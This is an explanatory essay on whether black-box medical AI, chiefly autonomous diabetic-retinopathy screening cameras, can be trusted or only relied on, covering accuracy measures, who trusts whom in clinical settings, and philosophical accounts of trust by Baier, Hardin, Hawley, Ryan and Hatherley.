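# Trustworthiness of black-box AI in healthcare: trust, explanation, interpretability and understanding

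## Black-box medical AI and the decision whether to trust it

A black-box medical AI system is a program that produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation in a way that people cannot follow, because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals and clinics use AI to read scans, warn of sepsis and identify patients who need a specialist. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, and that many AI tools work as black boxes. Philosophers, clinicians and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone should trust such a system and what would make that trust reasonable.

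### A retinal camera in a primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye exams, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) noted in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

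In a trial at ten primary care offices, staff with about four hours' training photographed each patient's retinas, and a program called IDx-DR analysed the photographs for diabetic retinopathy. According to Lee (2018), writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the program returns either "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or a negative result with advice to screen again in twelve months. The program gives no reasons for either result, and no eye doctor checks the photographs before the patient and the family doctor act on the result. In the trial, it caught about 87% of the patients who had the disease, and the FDA later authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

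Clinics now use such cameras routinely, though not yet in great numbers. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reported that 20 clinics of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, installed AI cameras over three years and have carried out just over 4,000 examinations. The cameras give a result within 30 seconds. The positive rate was 18%, and the cameras got a readable picture in only 72% of cases.

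If a doctor distrusts an AI eye examination, the patient will not necessarily see an ophthalmologist instead. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which every young patient in the group offered an autonomous AI examination at the diabetes visit completed it. In the group given a conventional referral and some education, 22% completed an eye examination. Patients can lose their sight through misplaced distrust of AI as well as misplaced trust.

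### From labelled photographs to a score

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) explained how a team at Google built an early system for this task. The team began with 128,175 retinal photographs. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded the severity of disease, giving each photograph three to seven grades. These grades, which served as the labels, are opinions. On one of the two sets of photographs later used for testing, all eight graders agreed on only a fifth of the images that the majority judged to need referral.

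The team trained a neural network, a very large mathematical function that computes a grade from the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The grade also depends on 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The team started with parameters from an earlier training run for recognising everyday objects. For each photograph, the training procedure compared the network's grade with the doctors' grade and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole collection many times and stopped when performance on a held-back portion of the photographs peaked. Given a new photograph, the finished network computes a number between 0 and 1, and the result is "refer" if that number is above a threshold the developers chose. The final system averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

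A doctor can give a specific reason for a referral, such as a haemorrhage close to the centre of vision. None of the model's 22 million parameters stands for a haemorrhage or any other feature. Each is a number that multiplies pixel values or the results of earlier multiplications, and its effect depends on all the others. Someone with the complete list and enough time could recalculate the score of 0.83 for one photograph and still not know what in the photograph produced it.

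The developers are in the same position. They gave the network pictures and grades but no definitions of lesions. Gulshan and colleagues thought it had probably learned to recognise lesions, but they wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown" and acknowledged that it might be using features that doctors ignore. The score may also depend partly on quirks of the equipment. If one make of camera were used mostly in clinics with very sick patients, a network could score well in testing by detecting the camera, then fail in a clinic that used a different one. The team used photographs from hundreds of sites and several camera types to make this less likely, but that doesn't show what the network computes.

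### Complexity and secrecy

Opacity of this kind comes from complexity, and publishing the parameters would not remove it. Opacity can also come from secrecy, since a company may withhold its parameters, training data or threshold for commercial reasons, even when the model is simple. Jenna Burrell drew this distinction in *How the machine thinks* (2016) and added technical illiteracy as a third form of opacity. This form depends more on the reader than on the system, since a course or an engineer's explanation can remove it.

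A regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but when a model is too complex to follow, the options are to build a simpler one, add a method of explanation, or accept that the calculation can't be followed and look for other evidence.

Abràmoff and colleagues built IDx-DR from separate detectors for the lesions that doctors themselves look for, such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result. An engineer at the company can therefore partly follow, in medical terms, how the system reaches a result, although most of the detectors are themselves neural networks. The family doctor gets only a one-sentence result, and the system is a black box to that doctor partly because the company chose to report nothing more.

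### Autonomous, assistive and generative systems

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) sorts the AI systems now in clinical use by how they relate to the clinician's judgement. A patient with diabetes may encounter every kind during one course of care.

An autonomous system returns a conclusion that no physician reviews at the point of care. The standard example is the eye-screening camera, which concludes only whether a patient should be referred to an eye specialist, who then makes the diagnosis. One current system, AEYE-DS, needs a single photograph of each eye. Clinics can now order the test and receive the result inside the Epic patient-record software in under a minute, according to a company announcement relayed in Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*.

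An assistive system produces output for a clinician to evaluate. At the referred patient's eye clinic, software may outline the retinal layers on a cross-sectional scan or mark where fluid has collected, and the ophthalmologist also looks at the scan. The largest test of this arrangement has been in breast screening, where Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised trial of AI support for reading mammograms in more than 100,000 women.

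Generative systems, which include the large language models behind chatbots, write prose. They are entering medical documentation, where they might draft the note of a visit or the letter back to the family doctor. They typically fail by producing fluent text that omits or invents a clinically important detail, and only a reader who knows what happened during the visit can catch the error.

The best data on use are for autonomous systems, and they show that use is low. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, summarised a study of records from 62 US healthcare organisations, in which 0.09% of patients with diabetes had an AI-read retinal examination between 2021 and 2023. The study relied on a billing code, so it missed unbilled examinations. The maker of IDx-DR reports that the system is in more than 1,000 clinics, a figure repeated in *Artificial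 intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The two numbers are compatible if each clinic uses its camera rarely. The Boston clinics averaged about 200 examinations each, though all of them had at least 500 patients with diabetes.

### What the accuracy figures count

Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, of whom 10 have retinopathy that needs referral, and the results come out like this:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
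|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| "Do not refer" | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 81 of 90, also 90%.

A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of "refer" results that are correct, here 9 of 18, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of "do not refer" results that are correct, here 81 of 82, or about 99%. Both depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If the same system were used in a specialist clinic where 50 of 100 patients had the disease, instead of 10, both values would be 90%. A referral would then be much more likely to be correct, and an all-clear somewhat less likely. *Autonomous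 AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported a sensitivity of 93% but a positive predictive value of only 60% in one of the AEYE-DS trials, where about one patient in eight had the disease.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the underlying scores separate sick patients from healthy ones, regardless of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 10 sick and 90 healthy patients make 900 such pairs. If the sick patient has the higher score in 864 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

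AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show which threshold is used in practice, a choice that matters to patients. Gulshan and colleagues ran their network at two thresholds on the same photographs. Moving from the stricter to the looser one raised sensitivity from 90.3% to 97.5% and lowered specificity from 98.1% to 93.4%. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed case, and the output "refer" doesn't show which threshold they chose.

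Hanhart and Zohar also argue that a high AUROC across a population entails nothing about whether the system has classified a particular patient correctly. They are right about AUROC, but a predictive value is more useful because it gives a probability for a patient drawn from a group like the one tested. Doctors use blood tests on this basis every day. However, a predictive value doesn't establish whether a particular patient belongs to such a group. Hanhart and Zohar imagine a 58-year-old with a negative result whose photograph was only just good enough for the system to accept. The published figures are an average over photographs both better and worse than that one.

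### Accurate, followable, deserving of trust

Several words that everyday speech runs together need separate meanings here. Their exact definitions are in dispute, but these will do to begin with:

- *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform as needed.
- *Trust* is reliance plus something more, which on different accounts is an expectation of goodwill, a commitment on the other side, discretion that one grants, or a readiness to stop checking.
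- *Trustworthiness* is being worthy of trust, whether or not anybody trusts.
- *Interpretability* belongs to a model simple enough in form for a person to follow directly from input to output.
- *Explainability* is the capacity of a system, or of a method applied to it, to give people reasons for its outputs.
- *Understanding* is a person's grasp of how things hang together, which shows in being able to predict, question and use them.

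A method's accuracy is separate from how easily people can follow it. Suppose the clinic replaced its software with a rule to refer every patient who had had diabetes for more than fifteen years. Anyone could follow that rule, but it would miss disease in people diagnosed more recently and send many patients with healthy eyes to the specialist. Gulshan's network was accurate in testing, but it is impossible to follow how it reaches its results. Sagona and colleagues think a long record of such accuracy could be enough to justify trust. They draw a comparison with acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism remains unclear after decades of safe use.

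Whether a program deserves a patient's trust is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the patient trusts it to do. IDx-DR is designed to detect retinopathy. Eleven people in its trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program flagged five of them. A patient who takes "negative" to mean "my eyes are fine" is trusting it with a task it does not perform. The answer also depends on the setting. IDx-DR could grade the photographs of 96% of patients in its trial, compared with the 72% in Boston. Accuracy figures usually describe only the patients whose photographs were readable, so the rest need another plan. Trust in the result also depends on the eye clinic, because even a correct "refer" helps a patient only if a clinic will take them. For this reason, the Boston team confirmed that a referral network was in place.

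A judgement about the camera has to start with who is trusting whom, and for what. The next question is whether anyone can trust a machine at all, or can only rely on it while trusting the people behind it. The answer determines whether a missed case can be a betrayal or only a failure. Both questions have to be settled before it is clear who needs to understand the system (the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the regulator) and what they need to understand about it. Their needs bear on whether to insist on an interpretable model, accept a black box with explanations attached, or go by evidence that the system is reliable. Each option implies a prediction about how doctors will behave, which experiments can test. The last question is what to tell the patient, because that depends on what the clinic has found out.

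## Identifying who trusts whom, and for what

Trust involves someone who trusts, someone or something they trust, and a task. Philosophers call this a three-place relation and write it as "A trusts B to do X". A woman with diabetes may trust her family doctor to adjust her insulin but not to read a photograph of her retina.

The phrase "trust in medical AI" doesn't specify who trusts or for what task, and "AI" could mean the program, the company that sells it or the clinic that runs it. A clinic manager and a patient might both say they trust the same eye-screening camera. The manager means the maker will repair it within a week, and the patient means it won't miss a bleeding vessel. Good repair records would justify the manager's trust but not the patient's.

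The philosopher Annette Baier described the relation as "A trusts B with valued item C", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*. In these terms, the patient trusts the clinic with her sight, which shows how much she could lose. Every trustor accepts at least the risk that the trustee will fail to do the task. Monitoring reduces the risk, but past a certain point, people who monitor more trust less, according to the encyclopedia's entry on trust. A useful description of a trust relation therefore covers the task, what the trustor could lose and what the trustor can check.

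Some trust doesn't seem to have a definite task. The philosopher Karen Jones objects that three-place accounts of trust miss "basal trust", a basic kind that terror often undermines (her objection is also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Medicine may depend on something similar. Klincewicz's *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* takes up Rosamond Rhodes's observation that patients seldom consider whether to make themselves vulnerable to a doctor. They trust the profession as a whole, and that trust extends to the doctor in front of them. But even if people trust in this general way, anyone who wants to know whether they are right to do so has to assess each task separately, because a hospital that is excellent at setting bones may be poor at choosing software.

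### The links around a retinal camera

When a family doctor's clinic uses an autonomous camera to screen for diabetic retinopathy, at least eight relations matter.

| Who trusts | Whom | To do what | What the trustor risks | What the trustor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Family doctor | Pass on the result correctly and arrange the eye appointment | Treatment that comes too late | Whether the appointment arrives |
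| Patient | Clinic or hospital | Choose a camera that works and train staff to use it | Lost sight, or a needless trip to a specialist | Very little, beyond asking who or what reads the photographs |
| Family doctor | Hospital | Test the camera on local patients and keep watching its results | Harm to a patient for whom the doctor is responsible | Local audit figures, if there are any, and letters from the eye clinic |
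| Hospital | Developer | Report trial results honestly and warn of faults | Harm to many patients, lawsuits, wasted money | Published trials and its own audit |
| Hospital | Regulator | Examine the evidence before the device goes on sale | Buying an unsafe device | The published decision and the conditions of use |
| Regulator | Developer | Submit complete data and sell the version it tested | Harm to the public and loss of authority | Trial data, inspections, fault reports |
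| Developer | Clinic | Take usable photographs and screen only suitable patients | Missed disease, and the blame for it | Image-quality records and complaints |
| Doctor and patient | The program | Grade this photograph | A wrong result for this patient | Whether the patient fits the conditions of use, but hardly anything about the grade |

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be a trustee at all, so the last row may describe reliance rather than trust.

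The patient has the most to lose, since a missed case could damage their eyesight, and is the least able to check the system. The developer has the training photographs and the test data, and risks only money or reputation if the system misses a case.

Most of these links depend on others. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a chain in which patients trust physicians to interpret AI outputs responsibly, physicians trust the tools, and institutions trust that the tools won't compromise professional standards. Klincewicz's conditions for warranted trust show where such a chain can break. He holds that a patient's trust in a medical statement is warranted if the doctor believes the statement and communicates it honestly, the patient takes this as a reason to believe it, the statement comes from reliable research or practice that the doctor is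 in a position to trust, and the patient relies on the doctor because she has good reason to think it does. Suppose a family doctor honestly tells a patient that the camera found no serious damage, without knowing whether anyone has tested the camera. Even if the result is correct, the doctor is not in a position to trust it, so the patient's trust is not warranted.

### Trusting the apparatus, relying on the result

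Hanhart and Zohar argue that clinicians can properly trust the apparatus around an AI system but should rely on the system's output without trusting it. The apparatus includes the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who licensed the device, the studies behind its accuracy figures, the hospital that bought it and the local monitoring of its results. Unlike a result on a screen, the people and institutions involved make commitments and can answer for breaking them. Hanhart and Zohar adopt a definition on which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's checks, and they think clinicians shouldn't relax their checks on an individual patient's result.

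The typical mistake, in their view, is to move from trusting the institutions behind a result to accepting the result itself without noticing. For example, a doctor might accept a negative result from IDx-DR because the FDA authorised the device, the hospital bought it and a journal published the trial. But to get enough cases, the investigators recruited patients who were more likely to have the disease. Average long-term blood sugar in the trial was well above that of the patients enrolled without this targeted recruitment. The trial's predictive values may therefore not hold at a family doctor's clinic, where retinopathy is rarer.

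Hanhart and Zohar go further and hold that authorisation, adoption and published accuracy, even together, never justify relying on the output for an individual patient. That seems too strong, since a high predictive value is a good reason to accept a result if the patient resembles those tested, and a family doctor can often find out something about whether she does. For example, a patient already diagnosed with retinopathy is outside the group the device is for. If she has noticed new floating spots or a shadow in her vision, she needs an eye doctor whatever the camera's result.

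### Colleagues are opaque too

Doctors have always depended on people whose reasoning they can't follow. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and be unable to explain how. Bearman and Ajjawi, whose work Hanhart and Zohar discuss, conclude that trying to see inside the black box is a mistake and that students should learn to work with opacity. Hanhart and Zohar agree that human expertise is opaque, but argue that depending on a program differs from depending on a colleague in three ways.

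If a doctor questions a radiologist's report, the radiologist can look again, argue about a particular shadow and take responsibility for a careless reading. A program can do none of this, and the model doesn't change when a doctor overrules it, because developers freeze it before the regulator clears it. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department worked out how the program's results related to their own. They were reading chest CT scans, and could scroll through neighbouring slices, adjust the contrast and compare earlier scans. Those in the other two accepted or dismissed the results without examining them. A single X-ray of a hand, for example, gave them almost nothing to check a result against. Whether a doctor can challenge a program therefore depends partly on what other evidence is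 available. A family doctor with a retinal photograph has little to check the result against, though an ophthalmologist could read the same photograph.

Programs can also make the same error across a whole group of patients, at every hospital that uses them. A tired radiologist, by contrast, may miss a tumour in one patient and find it in the next. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) discusses Optum software meant to direct extra care to the patients who needed it most. The software used health care costs as a stand-in for need, and it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. A second opinion from another hospital would not have helped if that hospital used the same software. Doctors who trained in the same way share blind spots too, so this is a difference of degree, but a flaw in a program can affect millions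 of patients, far more than one doctor's blind spot can.

Finally, a doctor has to decide about one patient, while a program's record describes a population. But a radiologist's success rate is also a population figure, and the program does compute its result from this patient's photograph. A colleague, unlike the program, can give a reason that applies to this patient, such as bleeding in all four quarters of the retina, which another doctor can check against a published grading standard. So the problem is again the lack of reasons, which the maker of IDx-DR could partly remedy by reporting which lesions the system detected.

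Bearman and Ajjawi are right that opacity alone is no reason to reject a source of advice. The important question is what a doctor can do about a doubtful answer, and Hanhart and Zohar want hospitals to ask it before they buy a system. The question comes up often because a program produces an answer for every case, whereas doctors consult colleagues mainly when they are in doubt.

### What the expert panel agreed on

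In September 2022, 18 researchers met for three days at a technical university in Lausanne to discuss what trust in medical AI means. They came from philosophy, computer science, ethics, medicine, public health and social science. The organisers invited some directly and chose others from those who had submitted abstracts. The group discussed definitions and agreed on five cases to study: a program that reads chest X-rays, a warning system for circulatory failure in intensive care, a tool for tracking disease outbreaks, a robotic hand brace that responds to brain signals, and Optum's software.

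Smaller teams then wrote up one case each under the same five headings: the setting, the people and organisations involved, the background that shapes attitudes, what makes the AI trustworthy, and what trust leads to. Finally, the panel compared the cases and commented on drafts in writing until every member approved the text.

Starke and colleagues report that a panel agreed on a minimal definition: trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretionary power over a specific health care task. The panel also agreed that trust exposes the trustor to risk, and that people should promote only warranted trust, defined as trust caused by the AI's trustworthiness. They advise institutions to focus on deserving trust rather than increasing it, because marketing can increase trust without improving the system.

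The trustor and the task vary widely between the cases. Patients wear and operate the robotic brace themselves, so they are its main trustors. Patients never interact with the chest X-ray program, which writes the report for any X-ray it classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. A hospital could reasonably trust it to pick out some of the healthy patients, but not to decide who is ill.

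The panel's makeup limits this consensus. The organisers recruited people who already worked on trust in medical AI, so the panel leaned towards the view that such trust makes sense, which some philosophers deny. Sixteen of the 18 panellists were based in Europe, and no patients, nurses or hospital administrators took part.

### Good and bad reasons for trust

Someone can trust a good system for a bad reason. To classify a case, it helps to ask whether the person trusts the system, whether the system deserves trust for this task, and whether the person's reason is relevant to whether it does. The trust or distrust is well placed in only two of the eight possible combinations of answers.

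| | The reason bears on whether the system deserves trust | The reason does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a system that deserves it | A clinic adopts an eye camera after studying its trial and auditing local results (well placed) | A clinic adopts the same camera because it is quick and easy to use |
| Trusts a system that does not deserve it | A doctor trusts a cancer-treatment program because its first recommendation matched the guidelines | A patient trusts a symptom checker because of its advertising |
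| Distrusts a system that deserves trust | A doctor gives up on a good sepsis alarm after one clearly wrong alert | A patient refuses an AI scan reading because of a conspiracy theory about the company's owner |
| Distrusts a system that does not deserve trust | A patient rejects a skin-cancer app because its developers used only pictures of much lighter skin (well placed) | A doctor rejects a faulty drug-dosing program because she dislikes all new software |

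The clinic that chose its camera for convenience has a good camera, and its patients benefit, but it would have bought a bad camera just as readily if that had been equally convenient. The doctor with the cancer program has some relevant evidence, but one match with the guidelines is far too little. The doctor with the sepsis alarm was right to ignore the wrong alert, but didn't need to give up on the alarm, because one bad output is weak evidence against a system with a good record.

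### Trust in institutions

Few doctors have the time or training to investigate an AI system, so they often leave that to others. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians felt unable to assess a system on their own, so they had to rely on the judgement of others, often the developers, but also expert review boards and internal regulatory bodies. "You won't have to understand everything either," one clinician said about working with AI specialists.

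These clinicians weren't sure that the institutions were doing the checking. One complained that in the EU's Medical Device Regulation "there is actually no clinical validation step", and wanted something like the phased trials for new drugs. Whether or not that describes the law fairly, this doctor depends on a regulator without knowing what it has established. The AI experts admitted that they, too, sometimes struggle to understand a system fully. One thought most doctors know a higher AUROC is better but assume the figure applies to every patient, when a model may predict well for some subgroups and badly for others. This resembles the slide from apparatus to output that Hanhart and Zohar describe.

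The study can't show how common such delegation is. Only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part, all from academic or specialist centres, and the original interviews were about what information clinicians need. Doctors elsewhere describe something similar. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), one doctor said of an AI program that "it seems more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it", and assumed that the institution had added safeguards. But a senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) wanted proof that a system "works safely in our patients and in our hospital".

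Patients delegate too. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), 86% of patients said they trusted health care institutions, although about half had little or no familiarity with AI. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cite a survey of men having prostate MRI scans, who held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers. One patient in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* explained his trust by citing good experiences with a hernia operation, a knee replacement and treatment for his shoulder. A successful knee replacement is some evidence that the local hospitals are competent, and a competent hospital is more likely to choose its software carefully, but it is no direct evidence that a program can find prostate cancer.

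Trust in an institution can be a good reason to accept an AI system, provided that someone there has evaluated it, which doesn't always happen. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test that Hanhart and Zohar cite, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. If each hospital had installed it because others had, its wide use would have been little evidence that it worked. Hospitals that want to investigate may also struggle to get information. Cano Abadía and Goisauf report research by Fehr and colleagues on radiology AI with the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The public documentation was often very thin, with gaps on training data and the limits of safe use.

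Philosophers also disagree about what makes an institution trustworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most would agree that people can trust institutions only if that trust resembles trust between people. But many accounts of trust between people require goodwill, and Starke and colleagues doubt that this requirement works for a large health system made up of many organisations. They would rather judge an institution by its competence, reliability and openness, and by whether it acts for the reasons that lead people to depend on it. By that standard, a hospital should adopt software like Optum's to improve patients' health, not to raise an insurer's profits.

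### Mapping another system

The same questions apply to any medical AI system. The first row of the table below is about a patient whose chest X-ray was cleared by a program without a radiologist, and the other rows are for the reader to complete. If nobody at a hospital can fill in a cell, the hospital should find out the answer before using the system.

| Who trusts? | Whom? | To do what? | What could the trustor lose? | What can the trustor check? | What can the trustor do if in doubt? |
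|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hospital | Use a program that doesn't clear X-rays with signs of disease | The chance of early treatment | Whether a radiologist saw the X-ray, by asking | Ask for a radiologist to read it |
| Clinician | | | | | |
| Hospital | | | | | |
| Regulator | | | | | |
| Developer | | | | | |

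## Deciding whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

People can rely on someone without trusting them. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar, Stan, who has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday morning for a month and come home at seven. In planning for next Monday, Stan relies on her doing the same again. Hatherley also imagines Brendan, whose family doctor has helped him through a painful chronic illness for fifteen years. When the pain gets worse, Brendan makes an appointment, confident that she can relieve it. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

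Most philosophers who write about trust agree that Brendan's attitude contains something that Stan's lacks, but they disagree about what it is. The answer determines whether a family doctor can trust a program that grades retinal photographs or can only rely on it. Ordinary speech doesn't help much, because people say that they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist, as Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) note in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*.

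### What trust adds to reliance

Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, thought that trust differs from reliance because it depends on goodwill. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, because they expect the new security guards to scare off poisoners and the shopkeeper to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also think he wants them to come to no harm. Similarly, Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had never depended on his goodwill. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

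Karen Jones proposed a more demanding account of trust in 1996, in which the trustor is optimistic about the other person's goodwill and also expects that person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. This describes Brendan and his doctor well, but it is a poor fit for a laboratory technician who never meets the patients whose blood she tests and may not think about them at all.

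Russell Hardin defined trust in terms of the trustor's interests rather than goodwill. In his view, I trust you only if I believe that you take my interests into account because they are mine. Hatherley quotes Hardin as writing in 2002 that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

Katherine Hawley argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves commitment. You trust someone with a task when you think she is committed to doing it and you count on her to follow through. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell her example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he never undertook to, so nobody is entitled to feel betrayed if he doesn't. Hawley also tested theories of trust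 by asking what they imply about distrust. She imagined an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she didn't commit. She would know about this person's ill will and couldn't rely on them for help, but she needn't distrust someone so honest. Commitment suits medicine better than goodwill does, because a patient can trust a surgeon who finds her tiresome, provided the surgeon has taken on the operation and means to do it properly.

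Another group of philosophers and social scientists treat trust as a calculation that requires no particular motive or commitment. The trustor estimates how likely the other party is to do the task, and weighs what she stands to gain and lose. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, calls this the rational account. It implies that Stan does trust Jane. Ryan's counterexample, which comes from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may find him reliable but would hardly call him trustworthy, and someone who looks only at his record can't see the difference. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet can differ over whether to trust him, and that people sometimes sign peace agreements with those who have broken their trust before.

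### Ryan's five conditions

Ryan breaks trust down into five conditions and shows which accounts of trust require each one. A is the trustor, B is the trustee and X is the task.

| Condition | Rational account | Affective account (goodwill) | Normative account (commitment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Required | Required | Required |
| A believes B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required |
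| A is vulnerable to B's actions | Required | Required | Required |
| A may feel betrayed if B does not do X | Not required | Required | Required |
| A thinks B has a particular motive | Not required | Goodwill towards A | A commitment to the relationship with A |

A patient at a clinic that screens with IDx-DR can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. She expects a correct result, the trial gives her some reason to think the program is up to the job, and she could lose sight if it is wrong. Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy all of these, and regards any present shortfall in competence as a problem for engineers. The difficulty is with betrayal and motive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

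1. To trust a program, as opposed to relying on it, people must be able to expect it to act out of goodwill or out of a commitment to them.
2. Goodwill requires feelings, including being moved by the fact that someone is counting on you. A program has no feelings.
3. A commitment requires an understanding of what one has taken on, and a party that others can hold responsible for breaking it. Nobody can hold a program responsible.
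4. The rational account makes neither demand, but what it describes is only reliance.
5. People can therefore rely on a program but cannot trust it, and it makes no sense to call it trustworthy.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion through agency:

1. Trusting someone involves believing that they have the right motives, or placing them under an obligation to do what one trusts them to do.
2. An AI system has no motives.
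3. An obligation can fall only on something that people could blame for failing to meet it. If a program's wrong diagnosis led to a death, people would look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.
4. So nobody can trust an AI system, any more than they can trust the sun to rise in the east.

Ryan and Hatherley's assumption about machines is hard to dispute for the eye camera. The program computes a grade from pixels, and no part of that calculation amounts to wanting the patient to keep her sight. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and in 2020 he set general AI aside as speculative. A chatbot that drafts a referral letter, discusses it with the doctor and apologises for a mistake is harder to classify. Its apology looks like the behaviour of something with commitments, but the apology alone doesn't show that the chatbot has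 any.

The assumption about trust is easier to challenge. Zanotti and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about both what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it, so they can't test a definition against agreed examples. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, observes that people speak of trust in animals, institutions and oneself, and of an infant's trust in a parent. These don't all meet the same conditions, since a dog can't make a promise and a baby has no view about its mother's obligations. If these are all genuine trust, then Brendan's trust in his doctor is only one kind, and a program that can't be trusted in that way might still be trusted in another.

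Ryan also refuses to call AI trustworthy because he fears that the word lets companies shift blame onto their products. This objection would stand even if the definition were wrong. Some philosophers argue that no one can fairly be held responsible for what a learning system does, because no one has enough control over it. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not escape responsibility for a crash by citing the vehicle's autonomy, and that companies have always had to answer for what they sell. Nickel doubts that the language of trust does much to obscure responsibility. He thinks responsibility is obscured more because many people design, install and maintain the same system. A missed case of retinopathy could result from the developer's threshold, a badly focused photograph or a clinic that never arranged the follow-up, and calling the camera "reliable" would not make it easier to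 work out who was responsible.

### What happens to trust in doctors

Hatherley also worries about how reliance on AI will affect the relationship between patients and doctors. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Authority over those decisions then passes to the program, and the patient depends on it for judgements that used to come from a person she trusted. She can only rely on the program, not trust it. This loss of trust could have medical effects, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

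This prediction depends on how good the programs become. In 2020 Hatherley cited a review of more than 31,000 articles that found only 14 comparing doctors and deep learning systems on the same test data. By 2024 Kelp and Simion took for granted that AI was much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers. Nickel remarks that the worry hardly depends on whether anyone can trust AI, because even patients who could trust the program fully might still lose a valuable relationship with a doctor.

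The eye camera replaces little of what family doctors do. They did not usually grade retinas before it arrived, and they still adjust the insulin and discuss the result. Many of the patients it reaches were not seeing an eye specialist, so they had no relationship of trust there to lose. Hatherley's concern is stronger where AI takes over a whole series of judgements from one doctor. Nickel answers that automation proceeds task by task and that doctors will remain researchers and managers of their patients' care, though he admits that something essential might still be lost.

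### Trust as relying with fewer checks

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied to Hatherley by defining trust without reference to motives. On their definition, a physician trusts a medical AI system if she is willing to rely on it without deliberately gathering or processing more information about how well it works.

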